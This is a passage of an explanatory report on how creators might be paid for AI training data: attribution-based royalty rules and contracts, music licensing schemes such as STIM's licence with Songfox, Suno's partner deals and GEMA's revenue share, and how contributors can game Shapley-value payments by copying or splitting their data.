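A fixed fee needs no score. Proportional shares use the size of every score, while a top-k rule only needs to identify the k highest. Deng and colleagues also consider a rank-weighted rule, which pays the second-ranked work half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on.

Suppose four songs have scores of 40, 10, 9 and 1 for an output, and the company divides $6 among the top three. Equal shares give each song $2. Proportional shares give them $4.07, $1.02 and $0.92, and rank weights give them $3.27, $1.64 and $1.09. An error that swapped the second and third songs would not change the equal shares, but one that swapped the third and fourth would send $2 to the wrong person.

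Deng and colleagues simulated these rules with their pop-song model, dividing the royalties from 500 generated pieces among the 28,000 training pieces. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the payments, which is 0 if every piece earns the same and close to 1 if a few earn everything. The last column gives the expected result if each output paid k randomly chosen training pieces, and is not from their simulation.

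| k | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Rank-weighted shares | Equal shares, random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.704 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.262 | 0.311 | 0.563 | 0.19 |

Deng and colleagues correctly describe k as a control that platforms can use to choose between concentrated and more equal incomes, but random payments would have been almost as unequal for small values of k. Most of the fall in inequality as k rises comes from spreading more payments over the same pieces, and would happen even if the scores were worthless. An equal distribution is therefore not evidence that a scheme has found the contributors. The simulation also counts pieces instead of owners, so one publisher could own many of the pieces that earn the most.

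### A royalty rate that depends on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues ask how large the royalty in their mixed contracts should be when scores are noisy. Their model sets a separate contract for each creator, who might be an independent artist or a record label. The creator receives

payment = f + ρ × â × π

Here f is the fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the catalogue's attribution score for a billing period and π is the platform's revenue. Creators dislike uneven income, so they value a contract at its expected payment minus α/2 times the payment's variance, where α measures their risk aversion. They accept the contract if this value is at least what they could get without it.

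The accuracy of a score enters through its informativeness, the slope of true contribution on measured score:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

The true contribution, a*, is the effect of leaving the catalogue out of training. If the score is the true contribution plus independent noise, I lies between 0 and 1. For example, I is 0.25 if catalogues that score 4 points higher have true contributions that are 1 point higher on average.

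In this model, a platform that only maximises profit pays a fixed fee and no royalty. A royalty makes the creator's income uneven, so the platform has to offer a higher fee to compensate for the risk, and it gets nothing in return. A royalty therefore needs a separate justification. Zhang and colleagues use the aim of aligning pay with contribution, and choose the rate that maximises

ρ × Cov(âπ, a*π) − (α/2) × ρ² × Var(âπ)

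The first term rewards payments that move with true contributions, and the second subtracts the cost of risk. At the maximum, a slight increase in ρ adds as much to one as to the other, so Cov(âπ, a*π) = α × ρ × Var(âπ). Zhang and colleagues assume that revenue is independent of the scores and measure contributions relative to their average. Revenue then cancels out, which leaves

ρ = I / α

They clip the result to between 0 and 1, so a negative rate becomes 0 and a rate above 100% becomes 100%.

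Suppose a platform earns $1,000 a month, so π is 1 when measured in thousands of dollars. A creator's true contribution has a variance of 0.04 and the noise in the score has a variance of 0.12. The score's variance is then 0.16 and its covariance with the true contribution is 0.04, which makes I = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. If α is 2, the royalty rate is 12.5%.

If the creator could get $100 a month without the contract, the fee has to be $102.50. The royalty averages zero but has a variance of 0.125² × 0.16 = 0.0025, so the creator wants an extra (2/2) × 0.0025, or $2.50, for the risk. In a month when the score is 0.4 above average, the royalty adds $50 and the creator receives $152.50. When the score is 0.4 below average, the creator receives $52.50. A profit-maximising platform would pay a flat $100 and save $2.50.

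The rate depends on the unit of money, which is a serious weakness. A risk aversion of 2 per thousand dollars is the same preference as 0.002 per dollar. If the platform kept its accounts in dollars, the formula would give 0.25 / 0.002 = 125, and the clipped royalty would be 100% instead of 12.5%. This happens because the criterion subtracts a cost in dollars from a covariance in squared dollars. Somebody has to decide how much money alignment is worth before the formula can set a rate. The formula still supports the more general conclusion that better scores justify a larger royalty.

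Zhang and colleagues write that better attribution benefits both creators and platforms. But in the version with one platform, the fee always leaves creators exactly as well off as they would be without the contract. Better scores bring their pay closer to their contribution but don't make them better off.

### Tests on audio and symbolic music

To measure informativeness, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sound recordings, on 475 tracks from 22 artists. They trained one model on all the tracks and 22 other models that each left out one artist's tracks. They then generated 200 outputs with the full model and measured how much worse each of the other models predicted them. They treated these differences as the artists' true contributions.

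The researchers compared them with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for models that generate images or sound by removing noise. Both methods ranked the artists poorly. The rank correlation per output averaged 0.050 for EK-FAC and 0.054 for D-TRAK. Ordinary correlations, which also reflect the size of the scores, were higher, at 0.188 and 0.177.

The methods ranked creators about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by more than a thousandfold. For each unit of true contribution, the median change in score was 7,966 under EK-FAC and 5.25 under D-TRAK. This change per unit also varied by artist, so it wouldn't cancel out, as a common factor would, if the platform divided a fixed pot in proportion to the scores. It was negative for six of the 22 artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, meaning that their scores tended to fall as their true contribution rose. Most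 of the estimates for individual artists were too uncertain to rule out chance.

After correcting for scale, Zhang and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each artist, which is the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the error. Their royalty threshold was a ratio of about 1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between score and contribution. At most one of the 22 artists met it, probably a classical artist with 31 tracks, who was the only one eligible for a royalty-based contract in their market simulation. That artist qualified for the contract only under D-TRAK and with a risk aversion of 1 or less. Under EK-FAC, the artist's scores had the wrong sign.

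The second experiment used a model that writes melodies and harmonies as symbols. Zhang and colleagues trained it on music by 100 artists and generated 500 outputs per model. LoGra clearly did better than TRAK, but no artist cleared the threshold under either method, and the typical ratio was about a tenth of the threshold. Deng and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.41 for LoGra with the same type of model and the same source of songs. Their test removed random subsets, and the effect of removing a single artist seems harder to predict.

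Zhang and colleagues measure the cost of inaccurate scores as a welfare gap, which shrinks as informativeness rises:

gap = Var(âπ) × (1 − I)² / (2α)

The audio methods closed about 10% of this gap compared with having no attribution. Closing half of it would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher, which would raise the typical artist's ratio from about 0.05 to 1 or more. The gap includes alignment as a benefit in itself, so it doesn't measure how much money creators or platforms are losing.

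The scores may also be more accurate than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalogue, so their "true" contributions include noise from randomness in training. If that noise were as large as in Vary and colleagues' image classifier, correcting for it would raise a ratio of 0.05 to about 0.27. The corrected ratio would reach 1 only if the noise had more than nine times the variance of the real effect. Noise that large is possible when the removed catalogue is small, and repeated training runs would show whether the low ratio comes from the scores or the test.

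The measured contributions may also partly reflect which model generated the outputs. They were positive in 97.6% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation that removing a catalogue makes the model worse. But the full model generated the outputs, and a model may predict its own outputs better than any other model does. Training a second model on all 22 catalogues would show how much of the measured contributions comes from this. The positive average also matters for the contract, because if the platform paid a royalty on it and revenue varied from month to month, the rate would no longer be simply I/α.

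A platform that had to pay now could reasonably distribute most of the money as fixed fees, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A top-k rule avoids the problem of scale, but with rank correlations near 0.05 it would often pay the wrong artists. Totals over many outputs might be more accurate than scores for single outputs if the errors average out.

### Smoothed scores, departing creators and weak incentives

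Zhang and colleagues also examine what happens if creators can change their scores before reporting them. Adding random noise would hurt a creator because it makes income less steady. Raising the average would be profitable unless monitoring made it costly. The most difficult case is score smoothing, in which the creator reduces the swings in the scores without changing their average.

In the example above, the creator gets $2.50 a month for bearing risk. Halving the swings cuts the variance to a quarter, so the creator needs only about $0.63 of that as compensation and gains the other $1.88. The creator gains from smoothing under any contract of this form with a royalty, because the contract still pays for risk the creator no longer bears.

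A statistical test could still detect smoothing by comparing the variance of the reported scores with the variance measured earlier. It would catch a 30% reduction in the swings at least 95% of the time after 50 billing periods, or just over four years of monthly payments. It would be simpler for the platform or an independent auditor to calculate the scores, so that creators never report them.

Another result is that when a platform offers every creator the same fee and royalty rate, those who can earn the most elsewhere leave first. Zhang and colleagues expect these to be the artists with distinctive styles, whose loss would harm the platform most. This is plausible for famous artists, but an obscure artist with a distinctive style may have no better offer.

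They also claim that losing several distinctive artists together does more harm than the sum of losing each one alone, because their styles complement one another. Complements have the opposite effect. Losing both the English text and its French translation from the earlier example does no more harm than losing either one. The joint harm exceeds the sum when the sources are substitutes, such as the two newspaper archives.

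In the model, some platforms also have little reason to improve their scores. Suppose two platforms compete for exclusive rights to a catalogue, and their scores have an informativeness of 0.3 and 0.2. If the second platform improves to 0.28, the creator still signs with the first, so the second earns nothing from its investment. The creator benefits because the first platform has to match a better offer from the second.

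Zhang and colleagues conclude that trailing platforms invest too little from society's point of view, but their proof doesn't support this. Until the second platform overtakes the first, the creator's gain equals the first platform's loss, so total welfare stays the same. After that, the second platform's profit equals the whole increase in welfare. They also assume that platforms can earn money from alignment. Without that assumption, platforms would pay fixed fees and have no financial reason to improve the scores.

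### Creators who respond to the royalty

The argument for a fixed fee depends on creators being unable to change how much they contribute. In an extension of the model, Zhang and colleagues let creators choose how much effort to make. A fixed fee doesn't reward effort, while a royalty encourages it until the extra risk outweighs the extra income. For three illustrative creators, the best royalty rate was about 98%, compared with no more than 37.8% under the alignment formula. A profit-maximising platform would also choose the higher rate, because it keeps everything above what the creator needs to accept the contract.

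This result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of risk is only about 2% of the cost of effort. If the two were equal, the same formula would give a rate of 62%, and if risk cost ten times as much as effort, 27%. The extension also requires scores that are the right size on average, and neither audio method came close to providing them. The case for a royalty is stronger for new work than for back catalogues, because effort can't change recordings that already exist and the argument for a fixed fee still holds for them.

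## Licences and payment schemes in use

Most payment schemes in use divide money by contract, number of works or catalogue size. A Swedish music licence uses attribution scores to divide part of its income, and several other music organisations are testing such scores. The music industry may have moved first because its collecting societies already keep records of who owns each song and how to pay the owners.

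### The Swedish licence

STIM, a Swedish collecting society for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, introduced a licence for AI music companies in 2025. Its first customer is Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users generate covers and new songs. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, STIM limited the repertoire to test the licence on a small scale. Members choose whether to take part. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that those who do must distribute their music through Cora Music, STIM's subscription service.

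Under STIM's licence, an AI company pays once for training and again for the music its model generates. STIM splits the training money equally among all the licensed works. It plans to divide the income from generated music by how much each work influenced the output, as measured by Sureel or another attribution company. Suppose Songfox paid 100,000 kronor for training on 1,000 songs, and its outputs earned rights holders another 100,000 kronor. Each song would get 100 kronor for training, and a song with 5% of the measured influence would get another 5,000 kronor.

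STIM describes attribution as relatively new and untested. Where the scores aren't reliable enough, it will divide the output income according to how the AI service used the works in training. If the service used every song in the same way, that would presumably mean another equal split. Licensees initially have to submit attribution analyses every month so that STIM can evaluate the technology. STIM's explanation sets no accuracy threshold for using the scores, although even the better methods in published music tests were far from exact. The equal split lets STIM pay songwriters for training while it evaluates attribution.

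STIM's *License for AI services* covers only one version of a model, so a company that retrains its model needs a new licence. This gives STIM a chance to renegotiate as the business grows. The company must use an attributor that STIM approves and report the influential works with their standard identification codes. Its users may release generated songs on streaming services, but films, broadcasts and large advertising campaigns need separate agreements. The company must also ensure that generated music doesn't reduce the royalty pool for conventional music.

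Simon Gozzi of the Swedish music rights group STIM said AI firms would pay a mix of licensing fees and revenue shares, with some of the value upfront (Desmarais, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*). *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* found no concrete examples of payments because STIM's licence was so new, and STIM doesn't appear to have published any since.

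### How Sureel measures influence

Sureel's technology is proprietary. Two of its patents describe methods it might use to calculate its scores, but a company may not use everything it patents.

*Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024) describes a system that estimates the combined influence of a creator's works while training the model on them, and stores the result in a "static attribution vector". The system bases payments for the model's outputs "at least in part" on this vector. If it used nothing else, each creator's percentage would be the same for every output, so a folk singer would receive the same percentage for a techno track as for a ballad.

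Sureel's method has to be part of the training process. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out that the STIM licence therefore couldn't help artists collect money from the models that the AI music companies Suno and Udio had already trained without Sureel.

Kuhn and Aykut's *Output-based attribution for content, including musical content, generated by an artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a system that splits a finished AI-generated song into segments, extracts musical patterns such as melodies, and turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features. The system then measures the distance between these embeddings and those of segments from the training songs. Creators whose music is closest receive credit, and can receive more if the resemblance appears in several segments or frequency ranges.

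The system can also score composition and recording style separately, because different people may own the song and the recording. A neural network learns to recognise compositions by giving covers of the same song nearly identical embeddings. It learns style in the same way from different songs on one album.

Kuhn and Aykut allow for a cut-off, such as paying only the top five creators or only those with at least 5% of the influence. If five creators had shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 6% and 4%, a 5% minimum would exclude the creator with 4%. If 100 creators had 1% each, it would exclude everyone, and the company would need another rule for dividing the money.

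The distance between embeddings measures resemblance, which was a poor guide to causal contribution in tests by Deng and colleagues. Sureel's encoder might do better, but somebody would have to retrain models to find out. Resemblance has the practical advantage that a songwriter can listen to both songs and dispute the result.

A similarity score doesn't establish infringement. Musicologize, a website about music copyright, gives the example of a track that scores 4% Billy Joel but infringes no copyright because the resemblance lies in elements that copyright doesn't protect. A licence can still require payment for that 4%, since the parties can agree to pay for influence that doesn't amount to infringement.

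### Who owns the attributor

CISAC's page describes the attribution technology in STIM's licence as "neutral, third-party". On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, which supplies that technology. By July, *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic* (Stassen) described Sureel as owned by Warner, which had not disclosed the price. Warner owns record labels and a music publisher with more than a million copyrights, so Sureel's scores could affect payments to its own parent company.

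Warner has promised that Sureel will remain a "standalone platform" for the wider music and AI industries. Warner's money may help Sureel improve its technology and add more catalogues. But an owner can usually change a subsidiary's managers, budget and priorities, and small technical choices could move a lot of money. Suppose a generated song earns $10 for rights holders, and its style comes entirely from a Warner recording while its composition comes from an independent songwriter. Raising the weight on style from 50% to 60% would move $1 from the songwriter to Warner.

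There is no evidence that Warner has influenced any scores, but independent publishers have good reason to ask who sets the weights and whether Warner can see reports on how AI companies use the publishers' music. STIM could protect its members by approving a second attributor or by having an auditor recalculate a sample of the scores. An audit would still be necessary under a different owner, because an attributor that depends on fees from AI companies would also have a conflict of interest.

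IMPEL and IMPF (2026), two organisations that represent independent publishers, announced a joint trial of Sureel on 29 July, seven weeks after the Warner agreement. Publishers will use selected works in a closed environment to see whether Sureel can detect the works' use in training, how it measures that use and whether the results could support fair payment. No AI company may train on the works. Sureel's chief executive, Tamay Aykut, said in the announcement that the company's role was to provide a "neutral, trusted calculation layer".

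The trial would be most informative if it included a model whose training data the publishers knew and a second model trained without some of their songs. The publishers could then check whether the songs with high scores had affected the outputs. Without such a comparison, they would mostly learn whether the results look plausible.

### Other agreements based on attribution

The Canadian collecting society SOCAN began working with the attribution company Musical AI in July (SOCAN, 2026). Musical AI analyses generated music and scores the influence of recordings and compositions separately. SOCAN has approved it as a technology partner, but the two are still exploring suitable uses and guidelines, and they have announced no payments. SOCAN wants all AI use to require the creator's consent, and wants payment when a work influences an output.

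Distributors, which deliver independent artists' recordings to streaming services, are also signing agreements. In July 2026, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution promised artists payments "tied to measurable contribution". Symphonic signed another licence in November with Sonilo, a startup that generates soundtracks from video and text. Sonilo offers attribution reports to help identify and pay rights holders. However, Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes that neither company has disclosed the financial terms or how many artists are taking part.

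Under the contract for Symphonic's standard AI programme, artists receive 80% of the net revenue that Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. They have to include their whole account, so they can't license only some of their recordings. They can't opt in and out freely during their distribution agreement, and existing licences may continue after it ends. Hypebot cautions that Sonilo's terms may differ.

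Outside music, Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes a similar system for images. Each time Bria generates an image, it takes less than 50 milliseconds to calculate which training images influenced the result and by how much, and it uses this calculation to pay creators. Bria also promises that identical outputs will always produce identical attribution. This consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a calculation can repeat the same error every time.

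### Payments by contract or by volume

The AI music company Suno has a much larger revenue-sharing arrangement. It launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 with music from its partners Warner, BMG and Believe. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), Suno shares part of its revenue with them from the first day, and they decide how to pay their artists.

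Warner's chief executive told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to*). If every subscriber paid the lowest listed US price, $8 a month on an annual plan, Suno would collect at least $16 million a month. The partners' share of the revenue is not public. In *Suno推v6授權模型，AI做歌的收入怎麼分？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) found no published payment periods, deductions or rates for individual artists, and advised musicians to ask their own label or publisher. Suno also hasn't disclosed how many recordings it trained on or whether each artist agreed.

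The best argument for this arrangement is that payments can start immediately, through accounts and contracts the labels already have, without waiting for reliable scores. But artists can't tell whether their share reflects their contribution, their sales or their bargaining power. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that the labels' settlements with AI companies have already led to new disputes over who should be paid. Warner could use Sureel to divide its share of Suno's revenue, though the reports of the deal don't mention such a plan.

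Payment by volume is easier to check. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide as companies that pay contributors in proportion to how much they added to the dataset. LANDR, a distributor that licenses its artists' music to AI companies, gives the artists 25% of the net revenue. If net revenue were $100,000, the artists would share $25,000, and an artist who supplied 1% of the dataset would receive $250, regardless of how much the music affected any model. Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* reports that LANDR also set aside $1 million for advances, which it recovers from artists' later earnings.

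Shutterstock pays photographers for each training image. Photographers can check the payment by counting their pictures, without access to the model. The weakness is that a thousand near-identical photographs of an office earn a thousand times as much as one picture of a rare bird.

ProRata's revenue share for news publishers rewards the use of articles in answers but leaves training unpaid.

### Revenue shares, levies and lost profits

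A collecting society can demand a share of revenue without measuring influence. GEMA, STIM's German counterpart, introduced an AI licensing model in September 2024. In *Two components*, GEMA asks AI music providers to pay rights holders 30% of their net income in Germany, which includes subscription fees and is calculated after permitted deductions. A provider with little or no income would owe a minimum based on how much music it generates, so it couldn't avoid payment by giving the service away.

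The second component covers later use of the music, such as when a café plays it in the background. GEMA wants rights holders to receive at least as large a share of that income as they would from music made entirely by people. *BumaStemra threatens YourNeuroTune over Suno-made AI background music* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Dutch dispute over this kind of use. YourNeuroTune sells Suno-made music to gyms, cafés and shops and, according to the collecting society BumaStemra, tells them they no longer need to pay the society. In November 2026, BumaStemra threatened to sue, citing GEMA's court victory against Suno in July.

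GEMA's model has the advantage of collecting revenue wherever AI music replaces licensed music. It sets how much the AI company owes, but GEMA's description doesn't include a method for dividing the 30% among individual songs. A society could use attribution to divide it, or fall back on an equal split as STIM does. The percentage itself doesn't come from a measurement either. Farchy and Blain observe that the overall share in copyright payments usually reflects professional custom and the balance of power between the parties.

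Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from November, proposes a compulsory system for the European Union. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into one fund. In return, rights holders could no longer opt that content out of training. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed portion for authors and performers. A fixed share would support libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

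Open Future argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the content in training data, because the largest AI developers make deals with the largest rights holders. A levy would also include small developers, who can't negotiate thousands of licences. The paper doesn't set the size of each share, and the collecting societies would still need a way to divide theirs. The levy would be hardest on creators who don't want AI companies to use their work, because they would have to put it behind a paywall or another access control. That would be a poor choice for a writer who wants people to find her essays for free.

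Farchy and Blain prefer to start with a voluntary marketplace, where AI companies could get access, permission and prices for defined catalogues in one place. It would need no new law but would help only those who joined. They also argue that payment is justified whether or not influence can be traced, because AI outputs compete with the human works that made them possible. Without new funding, fewer people might produce original work, and the models could then deteriorate as they trained increasingly on their own outputs.

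Removing one dataset from a general model's huge training collection usually has little effect, but a relevant dataset can be crucial in fine-tuning. A small music model trained on a known catalogue is therefore a better candidate for measured payments than a general chatbot. The general model's collection can still be valuable as a whole, as with the two newspaper archives, and a levy can charge for it without measuring each dataset's contribution.

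The economist Joshua Gans has proposed compensating creators for lost profits. If AI images reduced an illustrator's yearly profit from $40,000 to $30,000, she would receive $10,000, even if her drawings had almost no measurable effect on the model. This pays people who have been harmed without requiring anyone to examine the model's parameters. However, somebody has to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession or a change in taste. CISAC predicts that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenue by 2028, but a forecast for the whole industry can't show how much each songwriter lost. A novelist whose books greatly improved a model would also get nothing if her sales held up.

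### The schemes compared

Only the first five schemes in the table and ProRata's link payments to individual outputs or measured influence, and two of those are still trials.

| Scheme | What is paid for | How shares are set | Who measures | What has been paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM and Songfox | Training and generated music | Equally per work for training; by attribution for outputs, with a fallback | Sureel or another approved attributor | No examples published at launch |
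| SOCAN and Musical AI | Influence on generated music | By attribution, under rules still in development | Musical AI | No payments announced |
| IMPEL and IMPF trial | Nothing during the trial | Publishers are testing attribution | Sureel | Nothing |
| Sonilo and Symphonic | Training on licensed recordings | Undisclosed, with attribution reports | Sonilo provides the reports | Undisclosed |
| Bria | Influence on generated images | By attribution for each image | Bria | No total given |
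| Suno and its partners | Use of licensed catalogues | By contract; partners decide artists' pay | No public measure of contribution | Revenue shared since September 2026; amounts undisclosed |
| LANDR | Music licensed to AI companies | By share of the dataset | LANDR | First payouts promised by the end of July 2026 |
| Shutterstock | Training images | By number of images | Shutterstock counts them | A payment for each training image |
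| ProRata | Articles used in answers | A 50% revenue share for publishers | ProRata | No total given |
| GEMA | AI services and later use of their music | 30% of net income; split among songs unspecified | No attribution needed to set the total | No total given |
| Open Future | Training on public content | Percentage of EU revenue, paid through a fund | No attribution needed to set the total | Nothing; a proposal |
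| Gans | Creators' lost profits | By each creator's loss | Somebody must estimate the losses | Nothing; a proposal |

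## Contributors who split or copy their data

STIM's equal split of its training money gives composers a reason to register more works. In the Songfox example, a ten-minute suite would earn 100 kronor as one song but almost 500 as five, if STIM accepted the division. Shapley payments are based on what the data adds to the model, but contributors can still raise them without supplying anything new by entering under several identities. Economists call this false-name manipulation.

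A contributor can copy data by entering it under more than one name, or split it among several accounts so that nothing appears twice. Burnat and Davidson measure the result by the manipulation gain, which is the total payment after the manipulation divided by the payment for honest submission. A gain of 1 means that the manipulation earned nothing extra.

### When copying pays

Suppose A and C own similar recipe collections. A model trained on either one scores 6, and a model trained on both scores 8. At one dollar per point, A adds $6 when joining first and $2 when joining second. A's Shapley value is the average of the two, $4, and C's is the same.

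Now A registers an exact copy under a second name. Only the first of A's accounts to join gets credit for the recipes, because the second adds nothing. In a third of the possible orders, C comes before both accounts, and A adds $2. In the other two-thirds, A adds $6. A's two accounts therefore earn (2 + 6 + 6) / 3 = $4.67 together, and C's payment drops to $3.33, although the model is no better than before.

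With m accounts, C comes first in only one order out of every m + 1, so A's total is

6 − 4 / (m + 1)

Ten accounts would earn A $5.64. The total can never exceed $6, the value of A's recipes on their own. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same pattern holds whenever data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a set that contains the original. Copying never lowers the owner's total Shapley payment, each further copy adds less than the one before, and the total approaches what the data is worth alone.

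They also tested copying with neural networks that classified images and types of forest. In every test, the copier's share of the payments under the Shapley value rose with the number of copies.

Copying reduces the owner's payment when the data are complements. In the earlier example, an English text and its French translation were worth $12 together and nothing separately, so each owner earned $6. If the owner of the English text registers a copy under a second account, the two English accounts earn money only when the translation joins before both of them. This happens in a third of the orders, so their total falls to $4. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives a similar result for voting power. If two voters have five votes each and a motion needs six, each has half the power. If one of them splits into five voters with one vote each, their combined share falls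 to 1/6, because any of the five can now supply the one vote the other voter needs.

### When splitting pays

The owner of the English text would do better to split it. Suppose the model learns nothing unless it has both halves of the text and the translation. If each half has its own account, there are three accounts, and all of them are essential. Each receives a third of the $12, so the English owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, or from $6 to $8. Burnat and Davidson point out that such complements occur naturally in machine learning, for example when one contributor owns two rare classes of data. If a model needs the data of all n contributors and one of them splits into k accounts, the manipulation gain is

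nk / (n + k − 1)

Splitting can also raise a contributor's pay when data has diminishing returns. Suppose A and B each own two equally good batches of medical notes. The first batch added to the model is worth $8, the second $4, the third $2 and the fourth $1. A and B earn $7.50 each. If A puts each batch in its own account, each of those accounts adds $8 when it joins first, $3 on average when it joins second and $1 when it joins last. The average is $4, so A now earns $8 in total and B earns $7. A gains because each account can join early separately, when a batch is worth the most.

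Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that it raises the owner's expected payment when all the data comes from the same source and the average utility of s examples, u(s), satisfies

u(s+3) − 3u(s+2) + 3u(s+1) − u(s) > 0

With diminishing returns, this means each new example is worth less than the last, but by a shrinking amount. In the medical example, the drops are $4, $2 and $1. If the four batches were worth $10, $9, $7 and $4 instead, the drops would grow, and splitting would reduce A's payment from $15 to $14.67. Lee and colleagues note that the performance of learning methods levels off with more data of the same type, so the condition is plausible for real models.

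A contributor may not know which case applies, because the result depends on everyone else's data. But they could perhaps find out easily by registering a few extra accounts and comparing the payments.

### Why a full payout invites false names

Burnat and Davidson use the all-or-nothing example to prove an impossibility theorem. It says that no payment rule can do both of the following in every game where extra data never lowers utility:

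- pay every submitted identity its exact Shapley value
- ensure that nobody can earn more by replacing one identity with several.

The proof uses two contributors, A and B, whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must give each of them 1/2. If A splits into two accounts, so that the model needs all three accounts to produce any value, the same rule must give each account 1/3. A then collects 2/3, which is more than 1/2, so the rule fails the second requirement. The proof only uses utilities of 0 and 1, so the conflict doesn't depend on a complicated model.

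The theorem's first requirement already fixes every payment, so the proof shows only that the Shapley value is open to manipulation. But the argument works with just two of Shapley's axioms. Any rule that pays out the whole pool and treats interchangeable accounts equally must give the splitting contributor 1/2 of the pool before the split and 2/3 after it.

Agarwal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about copying in their data marketplace. If two sellers offer identical data, each receives half of the revenue. If one of them registers a copy under another account, that seller holds two of the three identical accounts and receives two-thirds. They prove that a marketplace with anonymous sellers cannot both pay out all its revenue and remove the gain from copying. A company therefore has to pay out less than the full revenue, find out who is behind the accounts, or change what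 it pays for.

### Rules that leave money unpaid

Under the raw Banzhaf value (before any rescaling), a contributor can't gain by splitting in the all-or-nothing game, because the payments don't have to add up to the whole pool. If A splits into k accounts, each one adds value only when all k others take part. A coin toss decides whether each of the others does, so the probability is 1/2^k. A's total is therefore k / 2^k, which is 1/2 with one or two accounts and 3/8 with three. The total falls after two accounts because each further account halves the pay per account without doubling the number of accounts.

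Han and colleagues prove a similar result for copying under diminishing returns. The first copy leaves the owner's Banzhaf payment unchanged, and further copies reduce it towards zero. The table shows what A would earn from the recipes. In the last column, the company scales the Banzhaf values so that they add up to the full $8.

| A's accounts | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Rescaled Banzhaf value |
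|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $4.67 | $4.00 | $4.57 |
| 3 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $4.36 |
| 4 | $5.20 | $2.00 | $3.76 |

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to divide a fixed pool in proportion to them makes a single copy profitable again. It also restores the full gain from splitting in the all-or-nothing game, where three equal Banzhaf values become three equal shares of the pool. A company that chose the Banzhaf value for its stability would lose this protection if it rescaled the payments.

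Another weakness of the raw values is that A can reduce a competitor's payment without reducing its own. When A opens a second account, A still earns $4, but C's payment drops from $4 to $3.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce a seller's Shapley value according to how closely the data resembles everyone else's. If the similarity between two datasets ranges from 0 to 1, the payment is

Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

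where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two sellers with identical data share $100 and λ is 1. Each gets $50 / e, or $18.39, and $63.21 goes unpaid even though both are honest. If one of them registers a copy, that seller's total falls to $9.02, so copying no longer pays. Agarwal and colleagues also work out how strong such a penalty must be. An owner with c extra copies has c + 1 accounts, so the penalty must cut the payment for each one to at most 1/(c + 1) of what it was.

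The other seller's payment falls even further, from $18.39 to $4.51. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) criticises the rule for leaving revenue unpaid and for failing to stop spiteful sellers, who would accept a loss to harm a rival. The rule also penalises people who happen to have similar data. Payments to the owners of the two newspaper archives would fall from $3.33 to about $1.23 each, though neither copied anything.

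Han and colleagues' Robust Shapley value gives less weight to small sets, where copies earn most of their money. In the recipe example, registering a copy reduces A's total from $4 to $2.67. C receives $2.33, which leaves $3 of the $8 unpaid.

Falconer and colleagues change the utility function instead. They study forecasts, such as predictions of wind power, that combine measurements from several sellers. Earlier markets work out what a forecast would be without one seller's measurements by estimating the missing values from the measurements that remain. Falconer and colleagues calculate what would happen if someone intervened to set the measurements, which removes the correlations that copiers exploit. They prove that the resulting payments resist copying, even by spiteful sellers. Their proof covers only regression models that are linear in their coefficients, and Lee and colleagues note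 that a utility function of this kind isn't always available.

### Paying groups of matching data

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping matching data before calculating values. They call the results quotient semivalues, after the mathematical term for treating equivalent things as one. The company first decides which documents match, using evidence such as identical files, close similarity, licence records or watermarks. It links matching documents, and all documents connected by a chain of links form one group. It replaces each group with a standard version, for example by keeping one copy of every duplicate. Finally, it calculates a Shapley or Banzhaf value for each group and divides that value among the accounts in it.

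In the recipe example, A's two accounts would form one group. The group would earn $4, the same as A would have earned honestly, and each account would get $2.

Burnat and Davidson prove that an owner gains nothing from a manipulation if the groups and their standard versions stay the same and the owner's accounts together keep the same share of each group. The payment for each group is the group's value multiplied by the owner's share, and neither changes. When these conditions fail, four terms limit the owner's gain: extra shares within existing groups, the value of copies that end up in new groups, changes in the values of the original groups, and errors in estimating those values.

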